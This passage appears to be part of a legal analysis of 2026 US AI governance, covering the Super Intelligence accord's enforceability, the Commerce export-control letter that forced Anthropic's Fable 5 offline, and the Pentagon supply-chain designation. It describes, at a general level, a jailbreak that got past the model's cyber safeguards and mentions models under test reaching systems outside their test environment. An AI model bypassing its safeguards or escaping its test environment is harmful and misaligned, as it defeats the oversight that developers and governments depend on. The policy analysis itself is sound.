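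Section 3(c) does not close these routes. Frazier and Rozenshtein describe the draft as "explicitly barred from becoming a licensing regime", but the clause only prevents officials from treating section 3 as the source of a licensing power. It does not limit what they may do under the Defense Production Act, purchasing law or export controls, and Trump could delete it with another order. The law firm Skadden wrote in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) that the framework could become a foundation for more substantial oversight, and advised developers to consider allowing for the 30 days in their release schedules.

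No existing statute, however, clearly lets a president require every frontier developer to submit each new model for government testing before releasing it in the United States. The Defense Production Act covers information, purchasing rules cover products the government buys, and export controls cover transfers to foreign countries and foreign nationals. A president who imposed a general testing duty by order would have to rely on a broad reading of one of these laws, and would face the same arguments that defeated the vaccine mandate in the Eleventh Circuit and the emergency tariffs in the Supreme Court. Congress would very probably have to create such a duty.

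The secrecy of the NSA's threshold would be a further obstacle to making it compulsory. The government generally cannot punish a company for breaking a rule that the company had no fair chance to know. In 2012 the Supreme Court threw out indecency findings against two television networks because the networks had not had fair notice of the standard. Officials would therefore have to publish the threshold or tell each developer what it was.

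Officials might also try to make a voluntary program compulsory in practice by hinting that companies that decline will lose contracts or face investigations. That would weaken the framework's main legal defense, because a developer under threat can no longer freely decline. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that officials may not use threats of regulatory action to make private companies suppress speech the officials dislike. A developer could cite the case if officials pressed it to hold back a model, but it would have to prove the threat and persuade a court that releasing a model is a form of speech, which the Supreme Court has not decided.

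## The September 2026 accord between the White House and AI companies

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed two documents about "Super Intelligence", his new name for AI. One is an executive order on the vocabulary that federal agencies use. The other is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which six AI companies promised to monitor the safety of their frontier models and bring in outside auditors. Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, reports the accord as a separate document. The order instructs only federal officials, and no statute requires the companies to keep the promises they made in the accord.

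### What the order changes

Trump issued the executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026) by citing the Constitution and the laws in the usual general terms. It is number 14434, according to *Trump Executive Order Bans "AI" for "Super Intelligence"* (Mills, 2026). Agencies must write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. They have no deadline for switching and do not have to edit documents they have already issued, according to *The government stops saying AI* (Inside the Suits, 2026). Some agencies were still using "AI" in early December, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026).

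Trump also gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a bill defining the new term. Until Congress passes one, "Super Intelligence" has the existing legal definition of "artificial intelligence". The lawyer Dickey also concludes in *AI by any other name?* that existing legal definitions are unchanged for now. Any testing duty that a legislature has written for "artificial intelligence" therefore keeps its meaning. A later president could restore the old vocabulary with another order.

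### What the companies promised

The accord is one page of text and one page of signatures. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia signed it, along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk for xAI. The White House's December list has SpaceX, xAI's parent company, instead of xAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which also train large models, are not among the six. The companies signed after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents in which models being tested reached systems outside the test environment.

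Mascellino describes four layers of checks. First, companies should have internal controls that monitor what a model can do, and whether it behaves as intended, during training and deployment. These controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways. Second, an internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator separately assesses the controls. Fourth, an independent committee of the company's board oversees the work and receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor.

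A company can hardly monitor a model's capabilities without testing it, but the accord largely lets the company choose the tests. The auditor's task is to assess the company's controls, not to test the model, so an auditor could find that a company follows its own procedures even if they miss a dangerous ability. The auditor also reports to the company's board, whereas government evaluators can examine an unreleased model themselves under the June testing framework.

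The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord leaves open the possibility that lawmakers or regulators will eventually codify the measures, but the companies committed to them regardless.

### The dates set in December

The accord had no deadlines at first. The administration's AI task force, chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, adopted its charter in October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). On December 3 its leaders met the six companies and agreed on dates. The table combines the list in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) with the White House wording quoted in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. The last column covers how an outsider could tell that a company had broken its promise.

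| Promise | Date | What would count as breaking it |
|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team to monitor model safety | December 31, 2026 | Having no such team |
| Hire an external auditor | December 31, 2026 | Hiring nobody. An unfinished audit would not count, because the companies set no date for finishing |
| Announce a process and timeline for putting technical controls in place | December 31, 2026 | Making no announcement |
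| Have minimum internal standards for those controls | January 31, 2027 | Having no standards. Weak ones would probably not count |
| Hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | January 31, 2027 | Little, because the companies only "will aim" to hold it |

Most of these promises are specific enough to check, which is an improvement on the September text. But they are promises to set up a process, so a company could meet every deadline and still release a model that performed badly in its own tests.

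### Could the government sue for breach of contract?

The accord is almost certainly not a legally binding contract. Trump told reporters that it was "morally binding", and a company's lawyers would quote this as evidence that nobody intended a legal obligation. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's description of the accord as "nonbinding". A contract also normally requires each side to give something, and the government does not appear to have promised the companies money, a license or protection from regulation in return for their commitments.

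Courts sometimes enforce a one-sided promise if someone reasonably relied on it and it would be unjust not to enforce it. The government might argue that it held back from regulating because the companies had promised to regulate themselves. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. But if the administration already preferred not to regulate, officials would struggle to show that they gave anything up because of the accord. A judge would also have to decide what "minimum internal standards" means and how much money the government had lost because a company had none.

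Members of the public would have an even weaker case. In *Astra USA v. Santa Clara County* (2011), the Supreme Court refused to let a county sue drug makers for overcharging its health facilities in breach of their pricing agreements with the federal government. Unlike those agreements, the accord does not rest on a statute or set actual prices.

### Breaking a public pledge as a deceptive practice

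Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) regards a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. A company can violate Section 5 without having signed a contract or broken a safety rule. If an AI developer told customers that an independent auditor checks its safety controls but had never hired one, the FTC would have a strong case.

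The FTC has enforced voluntary programs this way before. Under the Safe Harbor arrangement of 2000, American companies could choose to certify that they followed European privacy principles. The FTC treated false claims of participation as deception and brought dozens of cases under Safe Harbor and its replacement, Privacy Shield. It could likewise treat an AI company's advertising as deceptive if the company falsely claimed to comply with the accord.

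The comparison is less helpful when a company has made no claim to its customers. Trump published the accord on his social media account, and the White House published the December commitments on X. A company that never repeated them could argue that it had made a promise to the president rather than a representation to consumers. The FTC would answer that the company signed a document it knew would become public. The agency would have an easier case if the company had put the promise on its website or in its sales material.

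A company can also break a promise without having lied. If it meant to hire an auditor by December 31 and found one in February, its statement in December was honest. The FTC would have a stronger case if it could show that the company never intended to comply, or that it kept claiming to comply after it had stopped. The FTC could do little about the board committee promise, since a company can truthfully say that it aimed to hold a meeting and failed.

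Even a successful case might cost the company little at first. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement under section 5. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court also stopped the agency from using its power to seek injunctions to go straight to court for consumers' money. The usual result is an order on future conduct, with fines if the company violates it. In 2012, Facebook accepted such an order to settle FTC charges about broken privacy promises, and it paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating the order. A first case over a missing auditor would thus make the moral commitment legally binding only on the company in that case.

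Consumers cannot sue under section 5, so enforcement depends on whether the FTC chooses to act. In February 2025 Trump ordered independent agencies, including the FTC, to submit to closer White House supervision, and the next month he fired the agency's two Democratic commissioners. Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made FTC chairman in January 2025, attended the December meeting as a vice chair of the AI task force. The administration is therefore well placed to use section 5 against a company that breaks its commitments, but the FTC is unlikely to bring a case that the president opposes.

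State attorneys general are more independent. Most states have consumer protection laws modeled on section 5, and many let the state seek fines for a first violation. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court let a resident sue Nike under state law over its public statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories. The parties later settled, and California voters have since limited private suits to people who lost money or property. Still, the ruling supports treating a company's public account of how it operates as more than political speech, at least in California, where most of the six companies are headquartered.

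### What investors could do

Federal securities law prohibits false or misleading statements of material fact in connection with buying or selling securities. Investors who sue for fraud must also show that the company knew its statement was false or was reckless about it, and that the falsehood caused their loss. The law covers private companies that sell shares as well as listed ones.

Courts often dismiss such claims when the company has only stated an ideal. Hewlett-Packard shareholders sued over the company's code of ethics after its chief executive violated it. The Ninth Circuit rejected the suit in 2017 because shareholders could not reasonably treat such a code as a guarantee of his conduct. An AI company that wrote in its annual report that it "supports the goals of the accord" would probably have the same defense. But a statement such as "Our external auditor reviewed our controls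 in March" is factual, and the company would be liable if it knew that no review had taken place.

The Securities and Exchange Commission's case against the Brazilian mining company Vale shows how far the agency can go in policing companies' safety claims. It sued Vale in 2022, alleging that the company had manipulated safety audits and obtained fraudulent stability certificates while assuring investors that its dams were sound. One of the dams had collapsed in 2019, killing 270 people. Vale paid about $56 million to settle in 2023. Investors have a similar interest in whether an AI company's safety audits are genuine, especially now that several developers' models have broken into outside systems.

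Liability is stricter when a company first sells shares to the public. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can recover from the company for a material falsehood in its registration statement without proving that it meant to deceive. The 1995 law that protects many forecasts from private lawsuits does not apply to initial public offerings. Anthropic was preparing such an offering in September 2026. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's leaked prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Broad warnings like this help protect a company from later claims that it hid the danger, but they would not excuse a false statement about whether it had hired an auditor.

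Securities law protects people who lose money on investments, so it addresses safety only indirectly. A company that broke every promise in the accord but said so in its filings would not have committed securities fraud.

### Making the promises a condition of sale

Government purchasing is the most direct way to make the commitments binding. An agency that buys a model could write an outside audit into the contract. If the seller skipped the audit, the agency could terminate the contract for breach and, in serious cases, bar the company from other federal work. Under the False Claims Act, a seller that knowingly bills the government while hiding a material breach can owe three times the government's loss plus penalties. Employees can file the case themselves and keep a share of the money, which matters for safety controls that outsiders cannot see.

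An agency cannot simply enforce the accord against existing contractors, because signing a separate political document does not add terms to their contracts. New clauses could face the objections that defeated the vaccine mandate in the Eleventh Circuit, so an audit requirement is safest if it covers only models the government buys.

### The 2023 commitments and the change of president

President Biden had obtained similar promises three years earlier. In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to commitments that included internal and external red-team testing before releasing their most capable new models. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) announced the next group, including Nvidia, that September. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration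 Announces New AI Actions* (2024) reported that Apple became the sixteenth signer in July 2024. Five of the six companies in the 2026 accord, all except Musk's, had therefore already promised a president that outsiders would test their models.

Biden's officials presented the pledges as a first step. According to the summary in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the administration was also developing an executive order and intended to pursue bipartisan legislation. Biden signed the order that October, but Congress passed no testing law. The companies had said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on substantially the same issues took effect, so the pledges had no fixed end date.

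Compliance was uneven even while Biden was in office. Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), scored the 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed by the end of 2024. The average company earned about half of the available points, though OpenAI earned 83%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%. These scores probably understate what companies did, because a company that protected its weights without describing how would get little credit. But without that disclosure, customers and regulators also have trouble telling whether a company has kept its word.

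The pledges were not an executive order, so Trump did not have to revoke them in January 2025, and his administration had little reason to monitor promises made to Biden. The White House pages that announced them are now in a static archive. In March 2025 Anthropic removed a reference to the commitments from its website, then said after press coverage that it still stood by them. By then, keeping the pledges was a matter of company policy for developers.

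The 2026 accord could fade in the same way. A new president could dissolve the task force or simply stop calling meetings, and no company would have to report its progress to the government. The companies' internal safety teams and board committees might remain, since they have their own staff and routines. Amodei called the accord only "a start", according to Basu, and Anthropic might well keep its auditor without White House pressure. A company that saw the audit only as a favor to Trump would have less reason to renew the auditor's contract.

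A company that wants to leave sooner can do so without breaking any law, although it might lose goodwill with an administration that also awards contracts and decides on export licenses. Announcing the departure would be safest, because consumer protection and securities law penalize misleading claims. A developer that openly withdraws and corrects its website and filings faces little legal risk under either. If it quietly ends the audits while still advertising them, state attorneys general and shareholders could sue, even after the White House has lost interest.

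## The 2026 export-control letter and supply-chain designation against Anthropic

The June 2026 order and the September accord both leave companies free to decline. But the Trump administration also used compulsory powers against Anthropic twice that year. In June, the Commerce Department used export-control law to make Anthropic withdraw its newest models three days after their release. A few months earlier, the Department of War had used procurement law to label the company a supply-chain risk. Commerce lifted its controls before any court ruled on them. Two courts have ruled on the supply-chain label, one for Anthropic and one for the government.

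### From a jailbreak report to a shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of partners for defensive work.

On the evening of Thursday, June 11, Amazon told officials that its researchers had jailbroken the new model, or found a way around its safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. By Friday morning, at least five other companies had also called senior officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

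Officials spent hours on Friday unsuccessfully asking Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" that it did not describe. On this timeline, the call came about four hours before Commerce's letter, though some later accounts present the 90 minutes as the letter's deadline.

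The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. It was an "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes an export license requirement on one company without rulemaking. Anthropic now needed a license to send either model abroad or to give any foreign national access to it, even inside the United States. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

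Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, whom Lutnick had not told it to cut off. It announced this that evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and users had lost access by about 10 p.m. *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by KIRO 7, called the controls the government's most significant step yet to restrict access to the most advanced models.

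### The dispute over the test result

David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, gave the administration's account the next day. He wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had bypassed the guardrails separating the consumer model from the full cyber capabilities of Mythos. He said officials then asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, but Amodei refused. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks considered any bypass that let people operate a cyberweapon serious by definition. He said the administration had imposed the controls "reluctantly" and wanted to lift them once Anthropic fixed the flaw.

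Anthropic replied that officials had described only a narrow jailbreak, and only verbally. The technique was essentially to ask the model to read software and fix its flaws, and it had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

Anthropic published more detail two weeks later, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). In Amazon's tests, Fable 5 had identified several vulnerabilities and once written code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration.

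Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's paper at Anthropic's request. In the firm's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she called the tests routine defensive work and warned that blocking such work would make the model worse at repairing software. Anthropic's fix partly supports her warning. The company trained a new automated filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

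The public evidence favors Anthropic on the narrow question of whether the jailbreak gave attackers anything new. But that evidence is one-sided, because Anthropic ran the comparison and chose the outside reader, and Lutnick's letter gave no technical details. Jeffrey Kessler, head of Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). He named CAISI, Commerce's testing center, as the office that makes such assessments. Yet by Anthropic's account, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

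The two sides were also partly arguing about different things. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) distinguishes between controlling only capabilities that adversaries cannot get elsewhere and controlling any sensitive capability, however common. Anthropic argued that everything this jailbreak revealed was available to adversaries elsewhere. An administration official told Axios that no other model surpassed the bar Mythos had set, which is a claim about the underlying model rather than the jailbreak. Both could be right, since a better jailbreak might have revealed far more than Amazon's did. That possibility was a good reason to test the safeguards further, but a weaker reason to withdraw the model the same day.

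### How the controls ended

Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, and its technical staff met officials almost every day. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the controls, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) put the number at more than a hundred. On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), including which tests supported the decision, whether other models had the same capability, and what criteria Commerce would use to restore access.

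Lutnick partly relented on June 26. He let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees and to a list of approved organizations, including their foreign employees, but kept the controls on Fable 5. He also reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

On June 30, Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls, 18 days after imposing them. Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had committed to detect and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic also said it would give government evaluators earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power. A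 developer might offer the same things under the June order's voluntary framework, but Anthropic offered them while the government was keeping its main new product off the market.

Commerce kept the right to reimpose the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Lutnick set no criteria for reimposing it and promised no notice, hearing or appeal, as Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out. The firm had an interest in the matter because its lawyers represented an Anthropic customer that sued over the controls.

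### The law behind the letter

Lutnick could act without an executive order because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the government broad power over exports, and regulations under the Act let BIS apply that power to one company by letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) says BIS has fairly regularly sent such letters to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Those letters usually concerned particular customers, and no earlier letter had covered every foreign national in the world.

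The Act's penalties are also much heavier than those for ignoring an information demand under the Defense Production Act. A willful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison.

Lutnick cited two provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines. One, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), directs the Secretary of Commerce to control exports of emerging technologies essential to national security and permits interim controls, such as "informing a person that a license is required". An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before.

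The wording describes an is-informed letter almost exactly, but it covers only technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)". Subsection (a) sets up an interagency process for identifying such technologies, which must include a public comment period. Kessler told the House committee that Lutnick's letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. That may be true of is-informed letters in general, but in section 4817 Congress seems to have let Commerce skip only the rulemaking on the control itself, not the earlier step of identifying the technology.

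The government could answer that an interim control would be useless in an emergency if officials had to collect comments first. It could add that Commerce asked for public comment in 2018 on several candidate technologies, including AI. But naming a field as broad as AI as a candidate falls short of identifying the technology that Commerce controlled in June 2026.

The secretary also may not use section 4817 to control anything protected by section 1702(b), the part of emergency sanctions law that shields "informational materials" such as books and films. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats this shield as a limit on sanctions that the export regulations lack, so its readers could miss that the shield also limits section 4817. This could matter in a future case, but no court has decided whether a model or its answers are informational materials.

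The other provision, section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) require a license for "specific exports" when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in China, Russia or certain other countries. The text published by BIS names Russia's GRU among these services and requires officials to review license applications with a presumption of denial. Lutnick wrote that he feared such services could use the models. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported capabilities give this fear a factual basis.

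That fear is a weaker justification for a license requirement that covers every foreigner, including a lawyer in Canada. The government's best argument is that a customer anywhere can share an online account with a foreign spy, so controls on a few countries would be easy to evade. A court would still have to accept that "specific exports" can mean all exports.

### Weights, outputs and access

Both provisions require an export or a similar transfer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export* (2025), the regulation that defines the term, covers sending an item out of the United States. It also covers releasing "technology" or source code to a foreign person inside the country, called a deemed export. It excludes releasing object code, the version of a program that a computer runs.

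A model's weights fit these rules best. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) treats the weights as the technology itself, and a company that sends them abroad has clearly exported something. Even for weights, the letter is incomplete, because the regulations define "technology" as information required to develop, produce or use some other item, and Mayer Brown notes that Lutnick did not say what that item was.

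Ordinary users never receive the weights, which stay on Anthropic's servers. A control on the weights alone would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees, including some of the researchers the company needed to fix the jailbreak. The unenforced AI diffusion rule already covered the weights of some closed models.

Rozenshtein raises a more inventive possible basis for control: the model's outputs. If Fable 5 told a foreign user how to build a controlled hacking tool, the answer itself might be "technology", and Anthropic would certainly have released it to that user. This argument would support requiring a license for certain answers or ordering that they be filtered. But Lutnick named the two models and did not mention particular outputs, and a ban on all access also covers answers unrelated to controlled technology, such as those about cooking or contract law.

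The disputed answers would also be an awkward test case for the US government. When governments agreed to control "intrusion software" in 2013, the wording risked restricting ordinary security work, and the United States later helped negotiate exemptions for defensive activity. If Moussouris, who took part in those talks, is right that Amazon's researchers had the model do routine defensive work, the government would have to explain why the exemptions did not apply.

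Lutnick's letter depended most on the claim that access to a running model is an export, which was also its claim with the least legal support. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that letting someone use software remotely is not an export if the provider does not transfer technology or source code. Those opinions were still on the BIS website in June 2026. In a 2016 rule, BIS also said that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release of it. Someone who sends Fable 5 a prompt receives an answer but does not see the weights, the source code or the design.

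Commerce could respond by pointing to the risk of distillation, in which a rival asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing this. If enough questions can extract much of a model's ability, access looks more like a transfer of the technology. The Harvard Law Review essay answers with an analogy to object code, which the rule on deemed exports excludes even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from it.

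Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, points out the practical difficulty that users abroad get access to a capability, not possession of the technology. Officials may have good reasons to control that access. But under *Loper Bright* judges need not defer to Commerce's reading of the rules, and BIS had read them the opposite way for more than a decade. If a court had ruled on the question, the government would probably have lost on ordinary users' access but might have won on the model weights.

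### What the Remote Access Security Act would change

On January 12, 2026, five months before Lutnick's letter, the House of Representatives voted 369–22 to pass a bill to close this gap, the Remote Access Security Act (H.R. 2683). Crowell & Moring (2026) explain that BIS did not treat cloud computing services as exports, and that the bill would let the agency regulate and license remote access and punish violations. Supporters were mainly thinking of Chinese companies that rent advanced AI chips in foreign data centers.

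U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* defines "remote access" to include access that is "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent". According to Baker McKenzie (2026), BIS could extend existing controls to such access if use of the item could pose "a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. A model that can find and exploit software flaws could meet that test, and the government would no longer have to argue that a chat session transfers technology in order to control access to it.

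The bill would settle only some questions in the government's favor. Commerce would still have to show that a model is subject to American export controls, because the bill covers access only to items that already are. The bill also contains no test that a developer could use to find out in advance whether its model posed a serious risk.

Until the bill becomes law, it helps challengers, who can argue that the House would not have voted to grant a power Commerce already had. Courts give this kind of argument limited weight, because one chamber may pass a bill just to remove doubt. The advisory opinions are better evidence, since they show how BIS itself understood the law.

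### Why review in court is difficult

The U.S. Code section *Administrative procedure* (2024) exempts export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). Officials acting under the Export Control Reform Act need not follow the APA's rulemaking procedures. Challengers generally cannot use its provisions on judicial review, so a company cannot make the usual argument that an agency acted arbitrarily or gave poor reasons.

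It can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or acted entirely outside their statutory power. The Supreme Court takes a narrow view of the second argument. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), it required a challenger to show that an agency had acted far beyond its powers and violated a specific statutory prohibition, and compared such claims to a "Hail Mary pass". The most promising prohibition to cite against Lutnick's letter would be the one on controlling informational materials. It would be harder to win such a claim by arguing that Commerce had merely misread the word "export", even if that was the better argument.

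Judges are also reluctant to overrule the government on national security. In a law review article on export controls and AI, Cremean (2026) argues that courts will uphold agency decisions on exports. The government can withhold classified evidence from the public, and even a judge who doubts its technical claims may hesitate to restore access to something officials describe as a cyberweapon.

On June 23, Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech asked a federal court in Washington, D.C., to cancel the letter. Legion, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5 and said it had a contractual right to use the model. It argued that Lutnick had exceeded his authority under the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Legion also argued that Fable 5 and its answers were informational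 materials.

Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, and Legion dropped the case, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) notes. Anthropic itself had strong reasons not to sue, since a lawsuit could have taken months and negotiation restored its product in less than three weeks. HSF Kramer (2026) advised other businesses to consider negotiating too. If every company negotiates instead of suing, officials can keep using a doubtful legal theory without having to defend it in court.

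### A release stopped without a published standard

Trump's June 2 order was voluntary, so it could not have produced the events of June 12. Lutnick's letter took effect within hours because Congress had already granted the power and set the penalties, and the order's no-licensing clause did not apply to the letter.

Commerce also did not have to show that Fable 5 had failed a published test, because there was none. Hoefer observes that nobody had published a standard linking CAISI's findings to specific restrictions. Before June 12, a developer could not have known how easily a tester had to jailbreak a model, or what the tester had to obtain from it, for Commerce to intervene. Anthropic warned that if the government treated every narrow jailbreak this way, developers would have to stop releasing new models.

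Commerce could have taken the more regular route of placing models above a stated level of capability in a temporary export-control category, which Mayer Brown suggests for the future. Every developer would have known the threshold and faced the same rule. Remote access would have remained a legal problem, but no one could have accused the government of singling out one company.

The letter has also changed how companies see the voluntary framework. Kessler told the House committee in July that developers now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the path in the June order. One person familiar with the events told Axios that the result was a "de-facto licensing regime." The letter could also make companies more guarded. A cyber lawyer asked in Bloomberg Government why a developer would cooperate with government testing if it thought inaccurate results could lead to such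 drastic action.

Another export-control letter from Commerce may have less effect inside the United States. Lutnick's letter cut off American users of Fable 5 only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners. The company has since changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect information on citizenship and nationality. A developer that can reliably check this information could obey a similar letter and keep serving Americans. Export controls also work poorly against models whose weights are already public, partly because the regulations generally exclude published software.

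### The supply-chain designation

Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War began over contract terms. The company would not let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and the department wanted no such restrictions. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply its model without the restrictions, and to declare the company a supply-chain risk.

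Amodei said publicly that the threats contradicted each other, because one treated the model as essential to national security and the other treated its maker as a danger. It is unclear whether the government can use the Defense Production Act's priority power to demand a version of a product that the company does not sell. Hegseth chose the supply-chain designation instead, so no court had to decide that question. He announced the designation in late February, and it became formal in March after contract talks broke down (Fortune, 2026).

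The department relied on two procurement statutes. One, 10 U.S.C. 3252, lets the Secretary of Defense exclude a supplier from contracts for national security systems to reduce the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert them. The other, 41 U.S.C. 4713, gives agency heads a similar power over a wider range of information technology. The agency normally gives the supplier notice and 30 days to respond, unless it finds an urgent national security need. Neither statute lets officials stop a company from selling a model to the public, but losing military work can also drive away defense contractors.

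Anthropic sued in two courts (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label*) because Congress sends challenges under section 4713 directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. In the California case, Anthropic argued that the Defense Department had ignored the procedure Congress set and had punished the company for its speech (JURIST, *Anthropic sues US Defense Department over 'supply chain risk' designation*; Lawfare). AI scientists from OpenAI and Google, two of its main competitors, supported Anthropic in a joint letter to the court.

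The preliminary rulings differed. In late March, less than three weeks after Anthropic sued, the California judge temporarily blocked the designation before her. In April, the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other one.

In August, the California court found that the designation under section 3252 was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25, the appeals court upheld the parallel designation 2–1. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November, according to HSF Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

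The two rulings concern different statutes, so both can remain in force. A victory for Anthropic in California therefore does not remove the designation upheld in Washington. An official who can take the same action under several statutes needs the courts to uphold it under only one of them.

The appeals court's reasoning could affect companies other than Anthropic. Nearly every developer of a closed model can update it, change its safeguards or cut off a customer. If that ability is enough to make a supplier a risk, an agency could exclude a developer without testing its model. The government would probably say that it was worried about Anthropic in particular because the company had insisted on limits to military use. That answer makes the decision look more reasonable as purchasing policy, but it also brings the case closer to punishing the company for its views.

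### When pressure becomes coercion

The main precedent here is *Vullo*, the Supreme Court's 2024 decision on regulatory threats. Maria Vullo, who ran New York's financial regulator, investigated insurers over policies connected with the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group. The NRA alleged that she told the insurance market Lloyd's she would overlook unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. She also sent insurers and banks letters urging them to reconsider their ties with the NRA.

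The Supreme Court let the NRA's First Amendment claim proceed. Officials may criticize a group and try to persuade others to avoid it, and Vullo could enforce insurance law against insurers that broke it, but she could not use that power to punish or suppress the NRA's speech. To distinguish persuasion from coercion, lower courts consider the official's tone, the official's power over the listener, any reference to consequences, and whether the listener understood the words as a threat. The Supreme Court approved these factors but treated no single one as decisive.

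In its complaint over the designation, Anthropic accuses the government of using state power "to punish or suppress" disfavored expression, language close to that of the *Vullo* opinion. Its case is more direct than the NRA's because the government acted against the speaker itself, not against companies that did business with it. Anthropic had publicly opposed certain military uses of AI, which is clearly speech on a public issue.

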